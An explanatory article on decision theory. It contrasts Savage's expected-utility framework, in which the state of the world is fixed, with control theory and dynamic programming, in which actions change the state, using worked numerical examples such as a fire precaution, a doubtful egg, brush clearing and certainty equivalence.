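# Uncertainty about a fixed state and optimisation that changes the state in decision theory

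## Choosing under an unknown state and changing the state

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. In the version most students learn first, the state of the world is fixed but unknown to the agent, which picks the option with the best average outcome across the possible states. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this version its standard form in 1954. Engineers who build thermostats and autopilots instead treat action as a way to move the world from its present state to a better one. Economists who study insurance often also treat the state as something that actions can change. For example, a driver with full cover may drive less carefully, which makes accidents more likely.

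Both traditions use the terms state, probability and payoff, and they often lead to the same choice. On some problems, though, applying the first carelessly leads to the opposite choice from the second, as a very small example shows.

### A house and a precaution

An owner has a house worth 100, which a fire would destroy completely. The chance of a fire this year is 0.20. The owner can pay 5 for a precaution, such as replacing the old wiring, that lowers the chance to 0.05. Should the owner pay?

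The terms used here come from Savage (1972), *Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of the 1954 book. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and exactly one state is the true one. An event is a set of states. "Exactly one egg in this dozen is rotten" is an event containing twelve states, one for each egg that might be rotten. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage's example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The act "break it into the bowl" yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Savage sees no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequences in every state.

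Each consequence also needs a numerical value, and money is not always the right measure. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, imagines someone with empty pockets on a cold night, waiting for a bus that costs exactly one dollar. A stranger offers either a dollar or a coin flip for $2.02. The flip is worth $1.01 on average, yet taking the dollar seems quite sensible. Utility, a number that measures how much the agent values a consequence, explains why. If one dollar has utility 100 and $2.02 has utility 102, the flip has an expected utility of only 51. In the house example, using money as the measure of utility does no harm.

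The last ingredient is probability, here the agent's degree of belief in an event. Savage infers it from the bets the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of the utility of its consequence in each state times the probability of that state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, applies this to the choice between a year on a boat and a year at home. Living on the boat has utility 200 if the boat turns out seaworthy and 20 if not. The two are equally likely, so its expected utility is 110. Staying home has utility 100 in either case, so the boat is the better choice.

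For the house, the obvious table has "fire" and "no fire" as its states:

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the precaution | −5 | 95 |
| Do not pay | 0 | 100 |

Whether or not the house is going to burn, an owner who has paid for the new wiring is 5 worse off than one who has not. Not paying is better in both columns, so in the standard term it dominates paying. Expected utility gives the same ranking if both options are assigned the same probability of fire, p. Paying scores 95 − 100p and not paying scores 100 − 100p, so not paying is ahead by 5 whatever p is. At p = 0.20 the scores are 75 and 80, and at p = 0.05 they are 90 and 95.

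This is absurd, and it is easy to see where the absurdity comes in. An owner who pays faces a 0.05 chance of fire, and an owner who does not pay faces a 0.20 chance. With each row given its own probability, the scores are:

- Pay: 0.05 × (−5) + 0.95 × 95 = 90
- Do not pay: 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 100 = 80

The precaution wins by 10, with a score of 90 at p = 0.05 against 80 at p = 0.20. Both scores appear above, but anyone who uses the same p for both rows never compares them.

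### Why the column-by-column argument fails

Let p now be the chance of fire without the precaution and q the chance with it. The advantage of paying is then

−5 + 100 × (p − q).

The −5 is the loss within each column. The other term, 15 here, is the gain from moving probability from the bad column to the good one. The dominance argument omits this second term, which is valid only if p equals q. On these payoffs, the precaution is worth buying if it cuts the chance of fire by more than five percentage points.

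Suppose that the 5 buys a lucky charm instead of wiring. The payoff table is the same, but the column-by-column argument is now valid, because a charm doesn't change the chance of fire. So the four payoffs aren't enough to distinguish a sensible purchase from a silly one. We also need to know how the probability of each column depends on the row.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a well-known example of this mistake, in which a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities and probabilities to a similar case. Passing has utility 1 with study and 5 without, and failing has −8 with study and −2 without, so not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if she fails. But she is 90%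 confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

Titelbaum takes a less innocent example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A nation is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and it knows that its rival will follow its lead. War has utility −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is, while peace has utility 0 if both are armed and 50 if neither is. Disarming is therefore better by 50 whether there is war or peace. A believer in deterrence puts the chance of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms, which gives arming the higher expected utility, −10 against −30. With these payoffs, the formula above implies that arming is better only if it cuts the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. Two people who agree on every utility in the table could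 still disagree about whether arming has that large an effect.

Arguments that don't rely on dominance are also at risk. Neither act dominates in the boat example, but Thoma notes that the reasoning there also goes wrong if moving aboard somehow makes the boat more likely to be seaworthy. Suppose the chance that it is seaworthy is 0.4 if it is left in harbour and 0.5 if somebody lives on it. The year at sea scores 92 if we use 0.4, which is worse than staying home. But the sailor would actually face a chance of 0.5, which raises the score to 110 and makes the year at sea the better choice.

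As Titelbaum points out, Savage requires acts and states to be independent, so his theory does not apply to the table with "fire" as a column and does not tell the owner to keep the old wiring. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, lists this as one of three requirements. States must be mutually exclusive, they must cover everything that could happen, and the choice of act must not affect how likely they are. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, turn the independence requirement into a check to make before trusting a dominance argument. The check is to look for a way to divide the possibilities into columns whose probabilities do not depend on the act, and then see whether one act is still best in every column.

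*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses in which a state can be independent of an act. Logical independence requires only that every combination of act and state be possible. The fire table meets this requirement, since houses with new wiring sometimes burn and houses with old wiring mostly do not. Probabilistic independence requires that the agent's confidence in the state be the same whichever act it supposes itself to choose. Causal independence requires that the act have no influence on the state. The fire table fails both of the last two requirements, because the wiring changes the owner's confidence by changing the house. The choice between these two requirements makes no difference for the house, but it matters a great deal in cases philosophers have found where an act is evidence about a state without influencing it.

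### Learning, picking, shifting and moving

The owner could also spend money on things unrelated to wiring, and comparing these options shows what each picture describes well.

Suppose that furniture and paintings account for 40 of the 100, and that the owner can move them out for 10 without changing the chance of fire. With the old wiring, moving them out has an expected value of 0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 90 = 78, against 80 for leaving them. The owner therefore leaves them, and would do so at any chance of fire below 0.25. This is choosing the best option given one's beliefs about the state, since the choice affects how much the owner would lose in a fire but not whether one happens.

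Suppose next that a perfect forecaster offers to reveal in advance whether there will be a fire. The owner would move the contents out if the forecast is fire and leave them otherwise, for an expected 0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 100 = 86. Before any fee, that is 6 more than the 80 available without the forecast, so the forecast is worth up to 6. It has this value even though it prevents no fires, and one in five houses still burns.

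Learning the state and shifting its probability are easy to confuse, because both change the number that the owner would write down for "fire". A good test is to average the probability over what the owner might learn. The forecast moves the probability to 1 a fifth of the time and to 0 the rest of the time, so the average stays at the original 0.20. New wiring lowers the average to 0.05. Jeffrey draws a related distinction in a later text, *Decision*, where he says that in making a decision, deliberation rather than observation changes the agent's probabilities. He also remarks that one can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that one cannot affect the weather.

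Agents also differ in how much they can change the state. The owner can choose between a 0.05 and a 0.20 chance of fire. This is influence, the power to move a probability within some range. No amount of rewiring gives the owner control, the power to set the probability anywhere from 0 to 1.

So far every choice has been made once. Suppose now that the danger comes from dry brush around the house, which the owner can clear each spring at a cost of 5. The brush is tall now, and while it is tall the yearly chance of fire is 0.20. In a year when the owner clears it, the chance is 0.05. After a clearing, there is an even chance that the brush is tall again by the next spring; otherwise it stays low. The owner wants the house standing after two years. Doing nothing scores 64, clearing only in the first spring scores about 78, and clearing in both springs scores 80.5. The best plan, which scores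 about 83, is to clear in the first spring, look in the second, and clear again only if the brush has grown back. This plan is a policy, a rule that specifies what to do after each possible history of observations. Under it the owner changes the state over time, and learning and influence depend on each other, since looking at the brush is useful only because the owner can clear it.

Savage's framework covers learning about the state and choosing an act. A table whose probabilities depend on the act covers a single change to the state, like the new wiring. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes from moment to moment, covers the brush. Real problems tend to combine factors the agent can influence with factors it cannot, as when the owner can cut the brush but cannot bring rain. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a formula for such problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia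 of Philosophy sets out. For each combination of the factors the agent cannot influence, one calculates an act's expected utility over the factors it can influence, then averages the results.

Savage requires the state to be the same whatever the agent does, but it can still be an entire history. One of his examples of something to be uncertain about is the noon temperature in Chicago on every day for four thousand years. He also treats a whole plan as one decision, so "break the egg into the bowl, and have toast if that goes badly" is a single act. In control theory, a state is usually the condition of things at one moment, such as the height of the brush this spring, and next spring's state depends partly on what the owner does about the brush this spring. Because the two literatures use the same word for both, it is worth checking which sense an author means.

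### Is the conflict real?

Perhaps the two pictures only look opposed because "fire" was a poor choice of column. Schmidtz and Wright use smoking to show how much the choice of columns can matter. If the columns are "will get cancer" and "will not", smoking comes out ahead in both for someone who enjoys it, but it no longer comes out ahead in every column if they are "smoking causes cancer" and "it does not". Machina similarly treats a house with a lightning rod by counting the fire among the consequences and taking the strength of the lightning as the state. According to Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, one can recast any single-agent decision problem so that each state describes what every available action would lead to. If that is right, the two pictures may be one theory in two notations.

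Schipper argues that the recasting, even if it seems a harmless change of notation, limits what an agent's choices can reveal about its beliefs, and Savage wanted to infer beliefs from choices. The alternative, letting probabilities depend on the act, requires a separate estimate for each act, so the owner has to find out what new wiring would do. With policies, the number of options to compare grows very quickly. Savage thought it beyond human power to plan even a picnic by surveying every possible plan in advance.

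Some of the agents and institutions that people now build and rely on can change the state they reason about, and others cannot. A rain forecast does not affect whether it rains, but a published warning that a bank is about to fail may start the run that brings it down, and a tax rule based on last year's behaviour gives people a reason to behave differently this year. An AI system that only answers questions about a company's accounts seems to be in the position of Savage's cook, whose egg is good or rotten whatever she decides. If the same system can move the company's money, its position is closer to the house owner's. It is an open question whether it is still sensible to reason about such a system, or to design it, as though it could only find out about the state.

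## Savage's theory of 1954 and its fixed state

The example of the cook with the doubtful egg comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972). Most statisticians of the early 1950s applied probability only to repeatable events such as coin tosses. They held that the probability that one particular egg is rotten was either meaningless or else 0 or 1. Savage wanted a probability that measures one person's confidence in one proposition and can be inferred from what that person would choose.

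Others had already developed most of the ideas in Savage's theory. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently had the idea of measuring a belief by a betting price. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, give an example in which John thinks an event has a probability of 0.25. He has to name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and Patrick then decides whether John buys or sells the ticket at that price. If John names $10, he may have to sell a ticket he values at $25 for only $10, and if he names $40, he may have to pay $40 for it. So he names $25, and the price reveals his probability, provided that every dollar is worth the same to him.

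The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as known, as in a lottery, and derived a scale of utility from the gambles a person prefers. The statistician Abraham Wald treated statistics as a game against Nature, in which Nature picks a state, the statistician picks a procedure, and neither sees the other's move. Savage derived both probability and utility from a single set of preferences.

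### Acts as functions

The cook has three options, and Savage tabulates them like this:

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The cook's choice matters, because if she breaks a rotten egg into the bowl, she loses five good ones. Savage remarks that one might call consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". The cook's choice and the egg together determine which state of the person she ends up in, but her choice cannot make the egg good.

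She may also be unsure what her options lead to, such as whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage adds that question to the description of the world, which gives four states instead of two. Any ignorance about consequences can go into the states this way, so an act can remain a function that assigns one definite consequence to each state.

The table contains six different consequences and two states, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions from states to consequences. Three of them are rows in the table. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is rotten and no omelet if it is good, which no cook can bring about. The theory still requires the cook to have a preference between this act and every other.

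### The seven axioms

The notation f ≽ g means that the agent finds the act f at least as good as the act g, and f ≻ g means that the agent strictly prefers f. The letters x and y stand for consequences, or for the constant acts that yield them in every state. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, writes fAg for the act that yields what f yields if event A occurs and what g yields otherwise. An event is null if what acts yield in it makes no difference to the agent's preferences.

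| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent ranks all acts, and the ranking is transitive. | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
| P2 | States in which two acts agree do not matter to the choice between them. | fAh ≽ gAh if and only if fAk ≽ gAk |
| P3 | Learning an event does not change which consequences are better. | If A is not null: xAh ≽ yAh if and only if x ≽ y |
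| P4 | Which event the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′: xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′ |
| P5 | The agent is not indifferent to everything. | x ≻ y for some x and y |
| P6 | One can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act on any one of them reverses no strict preference. | If f ≻ g, then for any x some finite partition E₁, …, Eₙ has xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i |
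| P7 | If f is at least as good as everything g might yield in A, then f is at least as good as g given A (and likewise for "at most as good"). | If f ≽ g(s) given A for every s in A, then f ≽ g given A |

P2 is the sure-thing principle. To motivate it, Savage describes a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans were going to win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats were. He therefore buys without waiting for the result. Except possibly for P1, Savage knew of no other principle beyond logic itself that people accept so readily. But as Pawitan and Lee point out, the story compares two acts and is really about dominance, whereas P2 links two pairs of acts. They use bets on a race between three horses:

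| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

By P2, someone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. If C wins, f and g pay the same, and so do f′ and g′, so a win for C gives no reason to favour either bet in a pair. Expected utility satisfies P2 because the term for C winning is the same for both bets in a pair and cancels when they are compared.

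Many people still violate P2. The best-known case is due to the French economist Maurice Allais, and Pawitan and Lee present it as a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first choice, gamble I pays $500,000 on every ticket, while gamble II pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $500,000 on the rest. In the second choice, gamble III pays $500,000 on tickets 1 to 11, gamble IV pays $2,500,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and all other tickets pay nothing. Most people prefer I to II and IV to III. This violates P2 because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both gambles. Savage at first chose as most people do, then switched to III over IV and wrote that he had corrected an error. But P2 didn't determine which of his two preferences he should give up, and he could equally have switched to II over I.

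Savage thought the axioms were a crude description of how people behave, and he used them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". Nobody in Allais's example can affect the draw, but economists later showed in work on moral hazard that an agent who can affect the state has a further reason to violate P2, and P3 as well.

P3 depends heavily on how one describes a consequence. Savage's example is a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. The bathing suit seems better until the person learns that the picnic will be nowhere near water. If owning the suit is a consequence, learning the location reverses a preference, contrary to P3. Savage therefore says that buying the suit is an act. The consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everyone else swims. In *Neo-Bayesian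 Decision Making with Subjective Models*, Modica (1991) gives a similar test. "Umbrella in the rain" is not a valid consequence because it mentions the weather, and "umbrella" is not valid because it is not a condition of the person. "Getting pleasantly wet" is valid because it can come from a cold shower on a hot day or a hot shower on a cold one.

This way of saving P3 makes constant acts less realistic. In Savage's theory, whether x is better than y depends on a comparison between the constant act that yields x in every state and the one that yields y in every state. If x is a refreshing swim with friends, the constant act provides the swim even in states where the picnic is miles from any water. The more a consequence resembles an experience, the less likely it is that any real option provides it in every state.

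P4 allows a bet to measure belief. If a person would rather have a dollar prize depend on the brown egg being good than on the white one being good, they should have the same preference when the prize is a penny. Savage admits that they may not, since people may not bother to think for a penny. He deals with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

### From bets to probabilities and utilities

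The proof begins by defining likelihood through bets. An agent considers event A at least as likely as event B if, when offered the same prize on either event, the agent is willing to bet on A. P5 guarantees that some prize is worth having, and P4 guarantees that the choice of prize doesn't affect which event the agent bets on. P1 implies that the agent can order all events this way. P2 makes the order behave like probability. If D overlaps neither A nor B, then "A or D" is at least as likely as "B or D" exactly when A is at least as likely as B. Savage interprets this to mean that a consolation prize received if D happens should not affect which event a person bets on.

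Savage uses P6 to get numerical probabilities from an ordering of events by likelihood, and he defends it with a coin. If you would rather bet on B than on A, you could choose a coin and toss it so many times that adding any one particular sequence of heads and tails to A would not change your mind. It follows that you can divide the states into as many nearly equally likely pieces as you want, and estimate an event's probability by counting pieces. Suppose there are 1,000 pieces, and some set of 312 is no more likely than the event, but every set of 313 is more likely. Savage's bounds then put the event's probability between 0.311 and 0.314. As the number of pieces grows, the bounds converge to a single value.

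Utility comes next. Savage proves that for acts with finitely many consequences, the agent cares only about the probability of each consequence and not about which events produce it. Acts become lotteries, and the method of von Neumann and Morgenstern applies. Let the six-egg omelet have utility 1 and "no omelet, five good eggs destroyed" utility 0. Suppose that the cook finds a five-egg omelet exactly as good as a 0.80 chance of the six-egg omelet and a 0.20 chance of the disaster. A five-egg omelet then has utility 0.80. Suppose also that washing a saucer costs her 0.05 and that she doesn't mind wasting an egg. If p is her probability that the egg is good, her options score as follows:

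- Break it into the bowl: p
- Break it into a saucer: 0.95p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 + 0.20p
- Throw it away: 0.80

She should throw the egg away if p is below 0.25, use the bowl if p is above about 0.94, and use the saucer in between.

P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. In full, the theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7, there are a probability P and a bounded utility u such that

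f ≽ g if and only if ∫ u(f(s)) dP(s) ≥ ∫ u(g(s)) dP(s).

P is unique, and the utility is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. The agent need not know P or the utility; it only has to choose as if it were maximising this average. Savage did not at first realise that utility had to be bounded, and was surprised when he and the mathematician Peter Fishburn found this out after 1954.

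### Where the fixed state enters

None of the seven axioms mentions what the agent can influence. The setup of the problem already assumes that the agent's choice doesn't change the state. An act is a function of the state, and comparing f with g in state s means comparing what each would yield in that same s. This makes sense only if the state is the same whichever act the agent picks. Molnar states before listing any axioms that neither the menu of choices nor the decision alters the state. A horse race that is already over meets this condition, and Pawitan and Lee note that the theory applies unchanged to bets on such a race, as long as the bettor doesn't know who won.

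This condition, exogeneity, is the last of Machina's three requirements on states, and he uses the omelet to show how the other two can fail. States must be mutually exclusive, so the list can't include both "the egg is rotten" and "five-egg omelet", which may be true at once. The list must also be exhaustive. If the sixth egg is hollow, neither column of the table applies, because the cook doesn't get her six-egg omelet but hasn't ruined the other five eggs either. Machina doubts that anyone can guarantee exhaustiveness, and suggests adding a final "none of the above" state, whose consequences will be very ill defined. Where exogeneity fails, he moves whatever the agent can influence into the consequences, as with the lightning rod.

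Inferring a person's beliefs from their bets requires the state to be exogenous, meaning that the person's choices can't affect it. Savage offers a person a dollar for correctly naming a good egg. To remove other motives, the experimenter replaces both eggs with two that are certainly good, whatever the result, so the person's breakfast doesn't depend on which egg is rotten. Savage takes no precaution against the person making the brown egg good, because the eggs' condition is already fixed.

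If the race has not yet been run, however, a bet can affect who wins. Suppose the bettor is the jockey of horse A, who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. A has a 0.5 chance of winning if she rides to win and a 0.2 chance if she holds the horse back. A ticket that pays $100 if A wins is worth $50 to her, because she will ride to win if she holds it. A ticket that pays $100 if A loses is worth $80, because she will then hold A back. The first price implies that she gives A a 0.5 probability of winning, and the second implies 0.2. She has made no mistake, but no single number is her probability that A will win. Preferring a bet on A to a bet on B shows that a bettor thinks A is more likely to win only if placing the bet does not change the chances. Otherwise, it shows that the bettor thinks A would be more likely to win after a bet on A than B would be after a bet on B.

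Inferring a probability also takes many choices, since a single one reveals very little. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, observe that the method must assume that the state stays the same from one choice to the next, an assumption they consider highly hypothetical in many situations. Savage saw a related difficulty. A hot man might prefer a swim to a shower, and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, we can no longer find out whether he would have preferred the shower to the beer, because he is now choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man should rank all three in advance, knowing that the experimenter will draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. This reveals the whole ranking in one sitting, provided that the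 draw itself does not affect what he wants.

### Small worlds

Taken literally, Savage's theory covers a single choice, how to live. He calls this an extreme idealisation, in which "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life". He thought the idea stimulating but highly unrealistic, and used it "tongue in cheek" to study the limited problems that people actually face, which he calls small worlds. A small world ignores some distinctions between states without ruling out any states. For someone interested only in the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the small world, although it covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen.

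The consequences of a small world are simplifications too. In Savage's example, a man named Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan or a convertible. The value of the convertible to him depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of either car depends on his family's health and on inflation, even though he seems to be choosing between certainties. So what counts as a consequence in the small world is an act with uncertain results in the larger one. Savage even calls a consequence "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

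This creates a problem for measuring beliefs even when nobody can influence anything. Savage shows that a small world can satisfy all seven axioms and still yield the wrong probability. Suppose Jones thinks a warm summer and a cool one equally likely, and a convertible is worth 30 to him in a warm summer and 10 in a cool one. A ticket for a convertible if the summer is warm is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to him, and a ticket for one if it is cool is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Someone who treated the car as a fixed prize would conclude from these bets that Jones gives a warm summer a probability of 15/20, or 0.75. If there were also a cash prize worth the same in any weather, P4 would expose the error, because Jones wouldn't care which summer he bet on for cash. But if the value of every available prize depends on the weather in the same proportion, no axiom fails. Savage thought such a case was unlikely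 to mislead anyone, but he could not find a usable test for it and called that "ground for caution".

Modica raises a different doubt, about constant acts. Savage ranks consequences by ranking the constant acts that yield them, and on the usual reading of the theory a consequence is as good as its constant act. Modica argues that this makes sense only for an agent whose list of states is complete. People who suspect that they have overlooked a state will not regard "x in every state I can think of" as equivalent to x. They will prefer a very good x to its constant act, but they will prefer the constant act to a very bad x, because the act might turn out better than it looks.

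### Acts nobody can perform, and states nobody observes

Writers disagree about how much it matters that the agent must rank impossible acts. Molnar considers the requirement harmless, since one can add imaginary options to a list without changing the agent's preferences among the real ones. Gilboa and colleagues think its importance depends on where the states came from. Suppose an agent has three options, each of which may succeed or fail, and a state must specify the outcome of every option. There are then 2³ = 8 states, and 2⁸ = 256 functions from those states to success or failure. The agent must rank all 256, although it can perform only three of them.

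Their main evidence is a pair of experiments by Daniel Ellsberg from 1961. In one of them, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, yet would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". P2 forbids this pair of preferences, just as it forbids the matching pair in the horse race. The objection to these choices is easy to explain here because the states are the three colours, all eight win-or-lose bets on them are easy to imagine, and everyone can see whether a drawn ball is yellow.

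In the other experiment there are two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black and one with an unknown mixture. The bettor chooses an urn and a colour, and many people prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on. This also violates P2, but to show it, a state has to specify a draw from each urn. When the two draws differ in colour, a bet on black from the known urn pays the same as a bet on red from the unknown one. If both bets' payoffs are reversed in that event, the first becomes a bet on black from the unknown urn and the second a bet on red from the known urn. By P2, someone who preferred the known urn before the change must now prefer the unknown urn. But only one draw will take place, so the bettor will never find out whether the two would have differed. The theory also requires her to rank all 16 ways of assigning a win or a loss to the four possible pairs of colours,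 though she can choose only four of these bets.

Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the axioms are more persuasive when the states come with the problem than when an analyst has constructed them. A person may prefer betting on either side of a fair coin to betting on either party to hold the US presidency in six years. This preference violates P2, which she could satisfy by assigning each party a precise probability. If she has no grounds for any particular number, they argue, violating P2 may be less irrational than inventing one. They add that satisfying the axioms does not guarantee sensible beliefs, since someone who stays certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the evidence, violates none of them.

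A defender of P2 can reply that the two-urn argument doesn't require anyone to observe the odd event. The bettor only has to notice that her two bets pay the same if it occurs. This reply seems logically right, and it explains why many theorists still count both of Ellsberg's patterns as mistakes. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the 12 bets that no one can offer her.

Gilboa and colleagues say the problem gets worse when a decision maker suspects a causal link between her choices and external circumstances. Their examples include a president deciding whether to rescue a failing bank and an entrepreneur choosing between two industries. Neither will ever learn how the other choice would have turned out. A theorist can always give them a fixed state by defining each state as a list of what every option would lead to, but this state space is constructed, and most of it will remain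 unobserved whatever they choose.

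## Control theory from 1956: deciding when acts move the state

In Savage's theory, the owner who clears the brush each spring chooses one plan for the entire history. Control theorists in the 1950s instead worked through such problems one period at a time, which makes the best plan much easier to find.

### A state that moves

A controlled process has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability of every possible next state. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) uses this definition with n states and m actions. The house has three states: standing with tall brush, standing with low brush, and burnt down. If the owner clears tall brush, the house burns with probability 0.05, and the brush is tall or low next spring with probability 0.475 each. The present state must include everything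 about the past that affects the future. If brush grows back faster after a wet winter, the state must include whether the winter was wet.

The textbook chapter *Issues and Problems in Decision Making under Uncertainty* credits the mathematician Richard Bellman with dynamic programming, the standard method for solving such problems. Its central equation is

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{t+1}(s′) ].

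V_t(s) is the highest total payoff the agent can expect from time t onward if the state is s. The term r(s, a) is the immediate payoff of action a, such as −5 for clearing. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and V_{t+1}(s′) is the total payoff the agent can expect from there if it keeps choosing the best actions. The sum averages over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the available actions.

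The owner solves the equation backwards from the end. A house that is still standing after two years is worth 100. In the second spring, if the brush is tall, clearing it is worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90 and leaving it is worth 80, so the state is worth 90. If the brush is low, leaving it is worth 95 and clearing it is worth 90, so the state is worth 95. In the first spring, clearing the brush is therefore worth −5 + 0.475 × 90 + 0.475 × 95, or about 83, and leaving it is worth 0.80 × 90 = 72. The owner finds the same policy and score as before without listing any policies.

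Bellman's method saves more computation in larger problems. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 periods, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for a single period and more than 10⁹⁵ policies for all 20. Bellman's method needs only 600 calculations, one for each action in each state in each period. Savage's worry about surveying every plan for a picnic applies much less to problems with this structure, though the number of states can become unmanageable.

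Savage's cook can only find out whether the egg is rotten, whereas the owner's action changes the probabilities in Bellman's equation. The states in Bellman's equation also have values, so the owner would pay up to 5 to have low brush rather than tall brush in the second spring. In Savage's theory only consequences are good or bad, and a rotten egg matters only through what the cook does with it.

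The economist Theil (1957) drew a similar contrast in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*. In a static theory, the policy maker chooses an action, while in a dynamic one, they choose a strategy (Theil's word for a policy).

### Estimate first, then act

So far the owner has been able to see how tall the brush is. But an agent often has to move a state that it can't observe exactly, so it has to deal with both problems at once. In one important case, it can deal with them separately.

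Suppose that the agent wants to bring a number to 0 and that its loss is the square of whatever remains. Its best estimate of the number is 10, and the error in that estimate has variance 4. An action a adds a to the number, and then random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 adds to it as well. The expected loss is

(10 + a)² + 4 + 1.

The best action is −10, which leaves an expected loss of 5. An agent that knew the number was exactly 10 would also choose −10. Uncertainty raises the expected loss, and an exact measurement would lower it by 4, but uncertainty doesn't change how the agent should act on its estimate. This property is called certainty equivalence. According to the notes *Certainty equivalence*, the term comes from a 1956 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, and Theil had obtained a similar result in 1954.

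The property also holds over many periods if the loss is quadratic, the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and the noise is additive. Suppose the state is known to be 10, there are two periods, and the loss is the square of each action plus the square of the final state. Without noise, the best plan is to choose an action of −3.33 in both periods, which leaves a final state of 3.33 and a total loss of 33.3. With noise of variance 2 in each period, Bellman's equation still gives −3.33 for the first action. The best second action then cancels half of the state observed at that point, and the expected loss is 36.3. If the agent instead chose −3.33 both times without observing the new state, its expected loss would be 37.3. The noise therefore makes it useful to observe the state before the second action, but doesn't change the best first action. Theil's 1957 result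 likewise concerned only the first action of the best strategy.

Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* describes the resulting procedure, in which the agent works out what it would do with perfect foresight, then substitutes its best forecasts for the future values it doesn't know. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, from a series of online economics lectures, puts the forecasting first, which leads to the same decision. A forecaster could produce the forecasts without knowing what they were for, and a separate controller could choose the actions without knowing how reliable the forecasts were. The forecaster would be working on Savage's kind of problem and the controller on the engineer's kind. Hansen and Sargent find that a similar split remains possible, with only the forecasting step changed, when the agent distrusts its model and wants a rule that works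 tolerably well even if the model is somewhat wrong.

Certainty equivalence depends heavily on the quadratic loss. A driver parking close to a wall should aim to stop short of it by a margin that depends on how well she can judge the distance, because hitting the wall is much worse than stopping too early. The paper *Certainty equivalence* gives a more extreme example, in which an unknown quantity is almost always −1 but has a small probability ε of being 1/ε − 1. Its mean is 0, a value it never takes when ε is small, and acting as if it were 0 leads to nearly three times the loss of the best action.

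### When the effect of the action is uncertain

The separation can also fail with a quadratic loss. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), the economist William Brainard showed that when a government doesn't know how strongly its policies work, the best policy differs significantly from the best policy under certainty.

Suppose again that the state is 10 and the target is 0, but the effect of each unit of action is now either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The effect has mean 1 and variance 0.25. The squared losses are:

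| Action | Effect is 0.5 | Effect is 1.5 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −8 | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| −10 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Certainty equivalence would recommend −10, which brings the state to 0 on average. The expected loss from an action a is (10 + a)² + 0.25a². The first term measures how far the average result is from the target, and the second measures how widely results vary around that average. Larger actions increase the second term, so the best action is a little smaller, at −8, with an expected loss of 20 instead of the 25 from −10.

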